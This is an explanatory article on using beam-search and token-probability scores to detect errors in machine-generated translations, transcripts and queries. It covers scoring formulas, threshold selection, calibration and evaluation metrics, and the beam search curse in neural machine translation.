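# Beam-search confidence scores as a signal of errors in generated text and code

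## How beam search scores an output

A sequence-to-sequence model generates an output sequence from an input sequence, such as an English translation from a German sentence or a transcript from a recording. In this design, which dates from 2014, one neural network (the encoder) turns the input into numbers, and a second (the decoder) turns those numbers into text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Large language models also write token by token, with the prompt as their input, so most of what follows applies to them too.

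At every step the decoder gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. Decoding already produces these probabilities, so they are a convenient source of confidence scores, which are numbers that should be higher when an output is more likely to be correct. A translation service could hold back its low-scoring translations, and a database assistant could decline to run a low-scoring query. There are several ways to combine the token probabilities into one score, and they can rank the same outputs differently.

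### The probability of a whole output

For an input *x* and an output with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the input and the tokens already written. The last token is a marker that ends the output, so the model also assigns a probability to stopping. Malinin and Gales (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* that the same factorisation describes both machine translation and end-to-end speech recognition.

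Multiplying many probabilities gives a tiny number, so software adds their logarithms instead. The sum is the sequence log-probability. Since the logarithm of any number below 1 is negative, every further token lowers the total. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) call this property monotonicity in *Best-First Beam Search*. It lets search algorithms abandon a poor partial output, because its score can never rise. It also puts long outputs at a disadvantage, whether or not they are correct.

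The same product can score part of an output. For models that label phrases in a sentence, *How Does Beam Search improve Span-Level Confidence Estimation in Generative Sequence Labeling?* (2022) multiplies the token probabilities of a single labelled phrase, given everything before it, and reports that this is a solid baseline for estimating confidence.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and exact search

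The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding method uses them to choose the output. Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used Transformers library, gives a small example in its tutorial *How to generate text* (2020). After "The", the model gives "nice" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4, and all other words a combined 0.1. The most likely next word is "woman" (0.4) if "nice" is chosen and "has" (0.9) if "dog" is chosen.

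Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step. It picks "nice", then "woman", giving a sequence with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It never evaluates the tokens that could follow "dog".

Beam search keeps the *k* best-scoring partial outputs at every step, where *k* is the beam width. With a width of 2, the search keeps "nice" (0.5) and "dog" (0.4) after the first step. It then extends each with every word in the vocabulary, pools all the extensions and again keeps the best two. These are "dog has", at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and "nice woman", at 0.20. If the output ends here, the search returns "dog has". Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding.

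Real outputs are longer and end at different steps. Once a partial output reaches the end marker, it is complete and stops growing, but it stays in the beam as long as its score is good enough. Versions of the algorithm stop at different points. The version in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) stops once the best entry in the beam is complete, while the one Meister and colleagues describe continues until every entry is complete.

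Exact search would find the most probable output, but scoring every possible output is infeasible. Stahlberg and Byrne note that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe. For a 20-word output, beam search of width 2 scores at most 1.28 million extensions (2 × 32,000 × 20).

Stahlberg and Byrne use monotonicity to find the highest-scoring output without checking every one. They first run beam search and record the score of the translation it finds. They then explore the possible outputs depth-first, dropping any branch whose score falls below the record and raising the record whenever they find a better complete translation. In the toy example, a search that has already found "dog has" at 0.36 can skip every first word except "nice" and "dog", since the other words have a combined probability of only 0.1. It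 still has to explore "nice", at 0.5, but finds nothing there above 0.20, so 0.36 is the best possible score.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on 2,169 English sentences, translating into German, and counted how often ordinary decoding missed the most probable translation. Greedy decoding missed it for 73.6% of sentences and a beam of 10 for 57.7%. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed it for 53.6%. So the top candidate in a beam is often not the model's most probable output. However, a more probable translation can be a worse one, and very wide beams can reduce translation quality.

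Beam search can return a less probable output than greedy decoding, although Hugging Face's tutorial also states that it always finds a more probable one. Suppose the first token can be A, at 0.5, or B, at 0.4. The best continuation of A has a probability of 0.36, for a total of 0.18, while B has two continuations at 0.5, for a total of 0.20 each. A beam of 2 keeps both of B's continuations and drops A. If the next token has a probability of 0.9 on A's branch and at most 0.3 on B's branches, greedy decoding ends at 0.162 and beam search at 0.06. *Rectangle Search* (2023), a paper on search algorithms in general, lists as a known problem that a wider beam sometimes returns a worse solution. *Beam Search* (2022) describes a variant that provably never gives a worse result when the beam is widened. It fills the places in the beam in a fixed order, so that the continuations of a later entry cannot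 displace those of an earlier one. With standard beam search, changing the beam width is likely to change some outputs, and their scores may rise or fall.

### The basic scores

Suppose a model writes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, and its natural logarithm, −1.02, is the sequence log-probability. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-probability, −0.34. The exponential of that is 0.71, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. Some papers report the length-normalised log-probability and others the geometric mean, but both rank outputs in the same order.

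| Token probabilities | Product | Sequence log-probability | Geometric mean | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.36 | −1.02 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Ten at 0.9 | 0.35 | −1.05 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.2 | 0.17 | −1.80 | 0.91 | 0.2 |

The names of these scores vary a good deal between papers, so it helps to check the formulas before comparing numbers from two papers. *TRACE* (2026) uses "length-normalised log-probability" for the geometric mean and lists the ordinary arithmetic mean as a separate score (0.73 for the three tokens above). *Beyond WER* (2025), a study of the speech recogniser Whisper, uses "confidence" for the arithmetic mean along the beam search path.

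The first two rows of the table show why length matters. The three-token output scores slightly higher than the ten-token one by the product, but much lower by the geometric mean. Researchers usually normalise for length because longer sequences otherwise tend to receive lower confidence, as *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) notes. Penalising length would make sense if each token probability were the chance that the token is right, because the product would then be the chance that all of them are. But a long output usually has many acceptable wordings, which share the probability between them, so each looks improbable even when nothing is wrong with it. The product probably suits short outputs that must match exactly, and the mean longer text, but this would need testing on the task at hand.

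Normalisation also has a theoretical drawback. *MARS* (2024) notes that the normalised score does not correspond to an actual probability distribution. In the toy example, the geometric means for "dog has" (0.60) and "nice woman" (0.45) alone add up to more than 1. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalisation an ad hoc solution, and Stahlberg and Byrne likewise find no probabilistic justification for it. Other work reports the score as perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean, or 1.41 for the three-token output.

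A more practical weakness of averaging is that it can hide a single low-probability token, as the last row of the table shows. Nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.2 have a geometric mean of 0.91, slightly above that of ten tokens at 0.9. If the token at 0.2 is the amount in an invoice or a column name in a query, an error there may make the whole output useless, yet it barely affects the average. The lowest token probability reveals this weak point. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which applies these scores to generated code, uses it because a single low-confidence token may indicate an unreliable output. However, a harmless choice between two synonyms also produces a low token probability, and longer texts contain more such choices.

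An average also depends on the kind of text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how concentrated the next-token probabilities of five language models were at each position. Punctuation, formatting, digits and mathematical symbols had higher average certainty than ordinary words. When a word spanned several tokens, the later pieces had higher certainty than the first, presumably because the first piece largely determines the word. So an answer full of formatting or long, split-up words can have a higher average without being any more correct. But dropping the later pieces from the average did not consistently help.

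So far every score has used only the probabilities of the tokens that the search chose. Token entropy uses the rest of the distribution too. At position *i* it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{w} P(w \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)\,\log_2 P(w \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the result is in bits. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Take a chosen token at 0.5. If a single rival has the other 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If fifty rivals have 0.01 each, it is 3.8 bits. The token probability is 0.5 either way, but in one case the model has narrowed the choice to two words and in the other it has one favourite and a long list of alternatives.

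The entropy score for a whole output is the mean or the maximum of the entropies at its positions. Suppose the rest of the probability in the three-token example falls on one other token at the first position (0.9 and 0.1), one at the second (0.8 and 0.2) and two at the third (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). The entropies are 0.47, 0.72 and 1.49 bits, with a mean of 0.89 and a maximum of 1.49. The maximum identifies the least certain position, much as the lowest token probability does, while the mean can hide it. High entropy means low confidence, so its sign must be flipped to use it as a confidence score. Many implementations also compute entropy over only the most likely tokens. *Beyond WER*, for example, keeps the top 50 at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

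Beam search also returns runners-up, which makes it possible to calculate a beam-normalised probability, a candidate's probability divided by the total for all candidates in the beam. Suppose the beam holds one runner-up to the three-token output, with the same first two tokens but the rival third token, which has a probability of 0.3. The runner-up's probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, so the top candidate's beam-normalised probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.216) = 0.625. Malinin and Gales use these fractions as weights when they average uncertainty over a beam. They add a temperature setting that makes the weights more even. A temperature of 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each candidate's probability before normalising, which changes 0.625 to 0.56.

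The beam-normalised probability depends on the beam width. Adding a third candidate at 0.144 lowers the top candidate's value from 0.625 to 0.5, though neither the output nor the model has changed. With a width of 1, the value is always 1. The value can also be high when every candidate in the beam is improbable. If the only two candidates are at 0.0010 and 0.0001, the better one gets 0.91.

### What software returns as the sequence score

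In the Transformers library, a function named `generate` runs the search. With beam search, and with the option to output scores switched on, it returns a field called `sequences_scores`, which Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* describes only as the final beam scores. The formula is in a code example in Hugging Face's *Generation*, which rebuilds the field from the individual tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)}{(\text{output length})^{\lambda}}$$

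Here λ is the `length_penalty` setting. At 0 the score is the sequence log-probability, and at 1 it is the length-normalised log-probability. The parameter list in another edition of Hugging Face's *Generation* gives the default as 1.0, so the "sequence score" is the mean token log-probability unless a user or the model's own configuration file has changed the setting. A higher `length_penalty` favours longer outputs, despite its name, because the log-probabilities are negative and a larger divisor brings them closer to zero.

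A user on the company's forum asked, under the title *Text generation confidence*, whether taking the exponential of `sequences_scores` would give the model's confidence in its output. The result is not the chance that the output is correct, because it changes with a search setting. At the default `length_penalty`, it is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.90 for the ten tokens at 0.9. With a `length_penalty` of 2, it would be 0.99. The model gives that output a probability of 0.35 in both cases.

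Setting the penalty to 0 would recover the model's probability for one exact string, which can differ from the chance that the output is correct. If a sentence has two correct translations and the model gives each a probability of 0.45, either one scores 0.45, although the total probability of a correct translation is 0.9. The probability can also be too high, because a model that has learned something false can generate it with a probability near 1. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which studies mathematical question answering, adds that the tokens of a final answer can be highly likely given the reasoning steps the model has written, even when those steps are wrong.

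Options that discourage repetition or ban certain tokens also alter the scores during the search, and some of them leave probabilities that no longer add up to 1. Hugging Face strongly recommends turning on `renormalize_logits`, which corrects this. The divisor has also changed over time. The older documentation example in *How to get 'sequences_scores' from 'scores' in 'generate()' method* adds the length of the input to the length of the output. For a language model with a 27-token prompt, this would divide the −1.02 of the three-token output by 30 instead of 3, and the exponential would be 0.97 instead of 0.71. A cut-off chosen under one version could be meaningless under the other. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, mention that beam search in vLLM, a program for running language models, also adds length normalisation.

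### Three questions about a score

A beam-search score can be reliable in at least three ways, and it can succeed at one while failing at the others. It can rank the candidates for one input correctly, so that the best translation of a sentence scores highest. It can rank outputs correctly across inputs, so that sentences with bad translations score lower than sentences with good ones. It can also be calibrated, so that outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

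An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how a score can separate easy questions from hard ones without helping to choose among answers to the same question. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times, and all ten answers score 1. It gets the hard question right once, and all ten answers score 0. If each of the ten correct answers is compared with each of the ten wrong ones across both questions, the correct answer scores higher in 81 of the 100 pairs, ties in 18 and loses in one. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. Within either question, though, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every answer has the same score.

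Changing the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1 also makes them perfectly calibrated, without changing either kind of ranking. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes this point with two types of question, one that a model answers correctly 95% of the time and one that it answers correctly 5% of the time. A score equal to the model's accuracy on that type of question is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose between answers to the same question. Conversely, halving every score ruins the calibration without changing any ranking.

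Measurements on real models show a similar but less extreme split. Zhou and colleagues tested five language models on mathematics and science questions with four measures of certainty. For every model and measure, average certainty was better at separating questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at separating answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping compared sequence log-probability with correctness across eight decoding methods and six benchmarks. Within a benchmark, more probable answers were usually correct more often, most clearly in mathematics. The exception was an instruction-following benchmark, where models that had only been pretrained often showed the opposite pattern. Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relationship between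 probability and correctness among repeated answers to the same prompt.

Neither study is conclusive for beam search. Zhou and colleagues sampled their answers at random, whereas the candidates in a beam often differ by only a few words. In Zenn and Geiping's results, beam search was an outlier among the decoding methods, and it was the one with length normalisation built in. But the direction of the findings is encouraging for error detection. Beam search relies on ranking the candidates for one input, where these scores look weakest, while flagging errors with a common threshold only requires a score to rank outputs across different inputs. A team that sends the lowest-scoring tenth of its translations to a human reviewer doesn't need calibrated scores unless it also tells customers that a score of 0.9 means nine translations in ten are right.

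## Choosing a threshold and measuring whether it works

To catch errors with a confidence score, a system needs a threshold, below which it flags an output for review or withholds it. A low threshold lets more errors through, while a high one wastes reviewers' time or leaves users without answers. Suppose a database assistant has written ten queries and a person has checked them all:

| Score | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
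|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

### Four ways to set a threshold

The simplest method is to flag a fixed percentage of outputs, such as the lowest-scoring 20%. This needs no labelled examples and keeps the workload predictable, but it flags the same share whether the system made many errors or none. In the example, it catches two of the four wrong queries. A fixed cut-off on the score itself, like the one built into the speech recogniser Whisper, allows the number of flagged outputs to vary.

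With labelled validation data, a team can try every threshold and keep the one with the best F1. This measure combines precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong outputs that the system flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Flagging the four lowest-scoring queries catches three of the four errors with one false alarm, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. No other threshold gives a higher F1 here. F1 weights missed errors and false alarms equally, but they are rarely equally important in an application.

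A third method sets a target error rate for the outputs that the system accepts. To keep that rate at or below 10%, the assistant could accept only the top three queries, a coverage of 30%. The fourth method assigns a penalty to each outcome and minimises the total. The last column below assumes a penalty of 10 for an accepted error and 1 for a review.

| Method | Flagged | Errors caught | Errors among accepted | Total cost |
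|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 22 |
| Best F1 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 14 |
| At most 10% errors | 7 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 7 |
| Lowest cost | 7 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 7 |

Ten queries are far too few to set a real threshold. A system that is wrong half the time would still get three queries in a row right one time in eight. Picking the best of many thresholds also makes the result look better than it is, so a fair test needs a second set of labelled examples.

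Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that three of these methods (fixing the coverage, capping the error rate and minimising the cost) lead to the same kind of rule. The system accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and possibly chooses at random for those exactly at it. Because the score only has to rank inputs correctly by expected loss, a team with a good ranking can change its goal by moving the threshold, without building a new score.

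### Deriving a threshold from costs

If the score is a true probability of being correct, the threshold follows from the costs alone. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let *p* be the chance that an output is correct. Accepting the output costs 10 if it is wrong and nothing if it is right, which averages 10(1 − *p*). A review costs 1 either way. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

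$$10(1-p) < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.9$$

The threshold is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.99. If it costs twice as much, the threshold is 0.5. This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss some, the cost of those misses counts towards the cost of a review.

Chow's rule works without perfect calibration as long as each estimate falls on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, with a threshold of 0.8 it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

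Raw beam-search scores can fail even this easier test. Suppose outputs with a geometric mean of 0.91 are correct only 70% of the time. The rule would accept them at an average cost of 3 each, even though a review costs 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. For generated text, this could mean a separate threshold for each language pair or type of query.

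### Recalibrating the scores

Another remedy is to convert the scores into better probabilities, using labelled examples. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where *s* is the raw score, and *a* and *b* are the values that make the observed results most likely. With only two values to fit, it can work with a modest number of examples, but it fits poorly if the true relationship has a different shape.

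Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being correct never falls as the score rises. It sorts the outputs by score, counts each right one as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and averages neighbours wherever a higher score has a worse result. For the ten queries, it assigns 0 to the two lowest scores, 0.5 to the next two, 0.67 to the three from 0.80 to 0.90, and 1 to the top three. An estimate of 1 means certainty, which three queries can't justify, so the method needs much more data than this.

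Recalibration can make a score of 0.9 correspond to a 90% chance of being correct, but a strictly increasing rescaling cannot improve the ranking because it keeps the outputs in the same order. The lowest-scoring 20% are still the same outputs, and any old threshold can be converted to a new one that flags the same outputs. Platt scaling is strictly increasing as long as its slope *a* is positive. Isotonic regression has flat steps, so outputs within a step are tied and lose their original order. A better ranking requires information that the score lacks, such as the other candidates in the beam.

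### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that kept errors below 5% on the labelled examples may let more through on new ones, simply because the examples were lucky. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add a safety margin to deal with this. Their method needs a loss for each example, with a known maximum *B*. For error detection, the loss can be 1 if the system accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise. With *n* labelled examples and a target of α, the method chooses the lowest threshold *t* for which

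$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(t) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where *R̂*(*t*) is the average loss on the labelled examples. The second term treats the next, unseen example as if it had the worst possible loss. With 100 examples and a target of 5%, the system may accept four wrong outputs instead of five. With only ten examples, even a threshold that lets no errors through gives 1/11, or 9%, so the system would have to withhold everything.

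In return, the expected loss on the next example is at most α. This holds for any model and any score, although the system will withhold a lot if the score is poor. The guarantee is an average over both the labelled examples and the new one, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, so the expected loss for a particular threshold can exceed α. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on question answering with a target loss of 0.3. Over 1,000 random splits, the loss averaged 0.2996 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so it probably exceeded the target in roughly half of the splits, mostly by a small amount.

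The guarantee assumes that future data resemble the tuning data. Formally, the examples must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones together would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from one pool of documents meet this condition, but it fails when a threshold is tuned on news articles and then used on medical leaflets. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that reweighting the tuning examples can restore the guarantee, but only if the mix of inputs has changed in a known way and the relationship between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same. For other kinds of distribution shift, they show that the guarantee weakens as the difference between the two distributions grows. That difference is hard to measure for text, so labelling some fresh examples is probably more practical.

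The loss must also never increase as the threshold rises. The loss above meets this condition, but it measures accepted errors as a share of all inputs, and most users would care more about the error rate among accepted outputs. If a system withholds 80% of its outputs and accepts wrong ones for 5% of inputs, a quarter of the outputs users see are wrong. This error rate can go up as the threshold rises. For the ten queries, it is 17% with six accepted, 20% with five, 25% with four and zero with three.

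*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the approach to this error rate. The safety margin depends on how far the threshold moves when one labelled example is removed. In a test on image classification, with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated margin was only 0.6 percentage points. Adding it raised accuracy among accepted images from just below 90% to just above. Angelopoulos did not test the method on generated text, and the procedure for estimating the margin has not yet been proven reliable.

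### Setting a threshold without labels

Labelled examples take a lot of work to produce, and they describe the errors of one particular model. Niehues and Pham (2019), in *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, tried to choose a threshold without them. They translated each sentence with greedy decoding and with a beam of 8, and treated the translation as wrong if the two outputs differed. They then chose the threshold that best matched these makeshift labels. The labels are bound to be noisy, since the outputs may differ only by a harmless synonym or share the same mistake.

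To test the thresholds, Niehues and Pham used 1,177 sentence pairs in which people had marked mistranslated words. The model translated from German to English, and a sentence's score was its lowest token probability. The makeshift threshold had an F-score of 63.96 (out of 100), close to the 64.66 of the best possible threshold for the test data. However, 39.93% of the sentences contained an error, so flagging every sentence would have scored about 57, less than 8 points below the best threshold.

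In the same study, the 10% of sentences with the lowest scores included 17.66% of all the sentences with errors, and the lowest 20% included 33.19%. A random 10% would include about 10% of the sentences with errors, and the lowest 10% under a perfect ranking would include about 25%. So roughly 70% of the sentences in the lowest-scoring 10% contained an error, compared with 40% overall.

Niehues and Pham also trained an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct the translation model's internal states and does so less accurately for unfamiliar ones. When they computed token probabilities from the reconstructed states, the F-score with the makeshift threshold rose to 65.54, compared with 65.92 for the best possible threshold. When they used the reconstruction error alone as the score, the makeshift threshold fell further short of the best possible one, at 61.43 compared with 63.96.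 Greedy and beam search tend to disagree where token probabilities are close, so their disagreements probably work best for setting thresholds on those probabilities.

In speech recognition, Niehues and Pham tested only how well the scores ranked words, not the makeshift thresholds. When the largest of their four models scored its own transcripts, the lowest-scoring 10% of words contained 32% of the errors, and the lowest 20% contained 55%. Adding the autoencoder raised these figures to 37% and 61%. A stronger model could also check a weaker one. In the second-largest model's transcripts, the lowest-scoring 20% of words contained 58% of the errors when ranked by the largest model's probabilities, and 55% when ranked by the second-largest model's own.

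### Measuring ranking and calibration

AUROC measures how well a score separates correct outputs from wrong ones across all thresholds, whereas the share of errors in the lowest-scoring 10% or 20% measures this at only one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six of the ten queries are correct and four are wrong, which gives 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong query. The correct query scores higher in 20 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

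AUROC needs every output to be either right or wrong, which suits database queries better than translations. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) also works with graded quality. To calculate it, researchers remove outputs one at a time, starting with the least confident, and plot the average quality of those that remain. They then compare the area under this curve with the area for an oracle, which removes the worst outputs first, and often with the area for random removal:

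$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

With this formula, a perfect ranking scores 1, random removal scores 0, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) and *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) both use it. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) instead gives the plain ratio *A*(score) / *A*(oracle). For the ten queries, the first formula gives 0.74 and the second 0.91. A random ranking would score 0 by the first and 0.68 by the second, so a PRR that looks high could come from a ranking no better than random. Hashimoto and colleagues also report negative values, which the plain ratio cannot produce when quality is never negative, so they probably subtracted a baseline in practice.

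PRR values from different papers may not be comparable even when the papers use the same formula, because the result depends on how the researchers measure quality and how many outputs they remove. Fadeeva and colleagues, for example, stop the curve at a maximum rejection rate.

Calibration needs other measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts outputs into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct outputs:

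$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in bin *b*. If the ten queries are split into two bins of five, the top bin has an average score of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the bottom bin has an average score of 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.4. The ECE is 0.14. With one query per bin it would be 0.33, so an ECE means little without the number of bins.

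The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It needs no bins and reflects both calibration and ranking. The table compares the original scores with halved scores and with a constant score of 0.6, the overall share of right queries.

| Scores | AUROC | PRR (baseline subtracted) | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
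|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Halved | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE but cannot distinguish errors from correct outputs. The halved scores have the same Brier score as the constant one, although they rank the queries as well as the originals do. AUROC or PRR is the first metric to check for flagging errors, but Chow's rule also requires good calibration.

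### How common the errors are

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad outputs and also flags 5% of good ones. Applied to 10,000 outputs, it gives these results:

| Share of bad outputs | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Bad outputs among accepted |
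|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 82% | 2.6% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the first a reviewer would find nothing wrong with about 17 of every 20 flagged outputs, and might stop taking the flags seriously. Test sets often contain more errors than everyday use, so precision and F1 measured on them can be too high. A team can estimate the precision it will see by combining the detector's two rates with the error rate in its own data. Improving the model can also lower precision, since fewer errors are left to find.

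### How output length can distort the results

All of these measures require a person or program to decide which outputs are correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a program's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, they add noise and at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5, without favouring any method. It also shows that AUROC can be consistently too high or too low if the mistakes and the score both depend on the same thing, such as length.

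A confidence score can appear to detect errors when it and the measure of correctness both penalise long answers. For example, the reference answer to a question might be "Paris", and a model might reply, "The capital of France is Paris, a city on the Seine." ROUGE-L, a common automatic measure, compares the word sequences of the two answers. Only one of the reply's eleven words is in the reference, so its F1 is 0.17, and many studies count anything below 0.5 as wrong. The reply's sequence log-probability is also likely to be low because the reply has many tokens, so the low confidence appears to signal an error even though the answer is correct.

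Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of judging correctness, using eight confidence methods, four models and four question-answering datasets. The ranking of the confidence methods changed depending on how correctness was judged. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive when correctness was based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, but came last when another language model judged the answers. On 450 human-labelled answers, the language-model judges agreed best with the labels. The researchers recommend using such judges after checking them against human labels for each new task. They also warn against using the same model as both the judge and part of the confidence method, since its errors could then affect both.

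*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) similarly reports that measures based on word overlap overstated how well detectors of false answers worked, and that answer length could match some complex detectors. A simple precaution is to report the AUROC of length alone next to that of any new score.

Dividing a score by output length does not remove its length bias. Vashurin and colleagues measured how scores from the language model Llama 3.1 8B changed with output length in translation, summarisation and mathematics. As expected, sequence probability fell as outputs grew longer. But perplexity and mean token entropy, which average over tokens, had the opposite bias and made longer outputs appear more certain. Translation quality barely changed with length, so in translation these trends were mostly a flaw in the scores.

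Their correction fits a straight line that predicts uncertainty from output length, then subtracts the prediction from each output's uncertainty. A long translation then counts as uncertain only if it is more uncertain than usual for its length. Unlike Platt scaling, the correction needs no labelled examples, and it can change the ranking because it uses length as well as the score. In mathematics, longer answers were wrong more often, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues use labelled examples to estimate how quality changes with length, and add that part back. They report better results than with ordinary length normalisation in all three tasks.

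## Machine translation: why a more probable translation can be worse

Beam search ranks the candidate translations of a sentence by probability, and a wider beam usually finds more probable ones. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that widening the beam improves translations only up to a point. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian, and going beyond it lowered quality, especially without length normalisation. Researchers came to call this decline the beam search curse. Most of them measured it with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences they share with a human translation.

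Most of this research dates from 2017 to 2023 and concerns models built only for translation. There is much less evidence about translation by large language models.

### Search errors and model errors

*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes search errors, in which the decoder misses the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, in which the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. A wider beam reduces search errors, but it can't correct model errors and may expose more of them.

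Stahlberg and Byrne showed how serious the model errors could be. Their exact search makes no search errors, yet it did far worse than ordinary decoding on the same English–German test set:

| Search | BLEU | Output length / reference length | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, with the end marker as its only token. Greedy decoding and beam search avoided these empty translations only because they failed to find them. The most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. In three other models, it was empty for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) suggests that missing the most probable output may be an advantage, since narrow beams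 produce sensible text from models whose most probable output is often empty.

### Why short outputs score well

The sequence log-probability falls with every token, and an empty translation has only one, the end marker. Suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at the first position. A good translation with 20 tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of 0.012, well above that of the empty one. With 40 such tokens, the probability drops to 0.00013, and the empty translation is more probable.

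A beam of 10 would probably still miss the empty translation. The end marker would have to be among the ten best first tokens, and then stay in the beam while competing with partial translations that are only a few tokens long and still have high probabilities. A wider beam makes it more likely to stay. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains that beam search gets better at finding short sentences as the beam grows.

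Banning empty translations does not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. When they forced exact search to match the length of the beam search output, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU on the sentences that exact search could finish, so most of the damage came from choosing the wrong length. With length normalisation, exact search scored 36.4 and a beam of 10 scored 36.3. Thorough search was no longer harmful, but both scores were below the 37.0 that a beam of 10 reached without normalisation.

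*Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) compared a beam of 400 with a beam of 5 and grouped the outputs by how they had changed. The smallest group, reasonable translations that stopped too early with the larger beam, accounted for most of the loss in quality.

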